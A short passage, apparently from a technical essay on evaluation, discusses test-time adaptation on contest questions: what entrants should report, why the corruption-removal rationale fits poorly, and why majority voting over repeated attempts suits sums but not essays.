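As with corruption benchmarks, an entrant should report the score before adaptation, the number of passes through the questions and the result on a separate set of questions. The original reason for adapting applies less well, because contest questions share no corruption, such as haze in images, that the model could measure and remove. What it learns from them is closer to practice at the task. The method also needs a majority answer among repeated attempts, which is possible for sums but not for essays, because essays don't match exactly.
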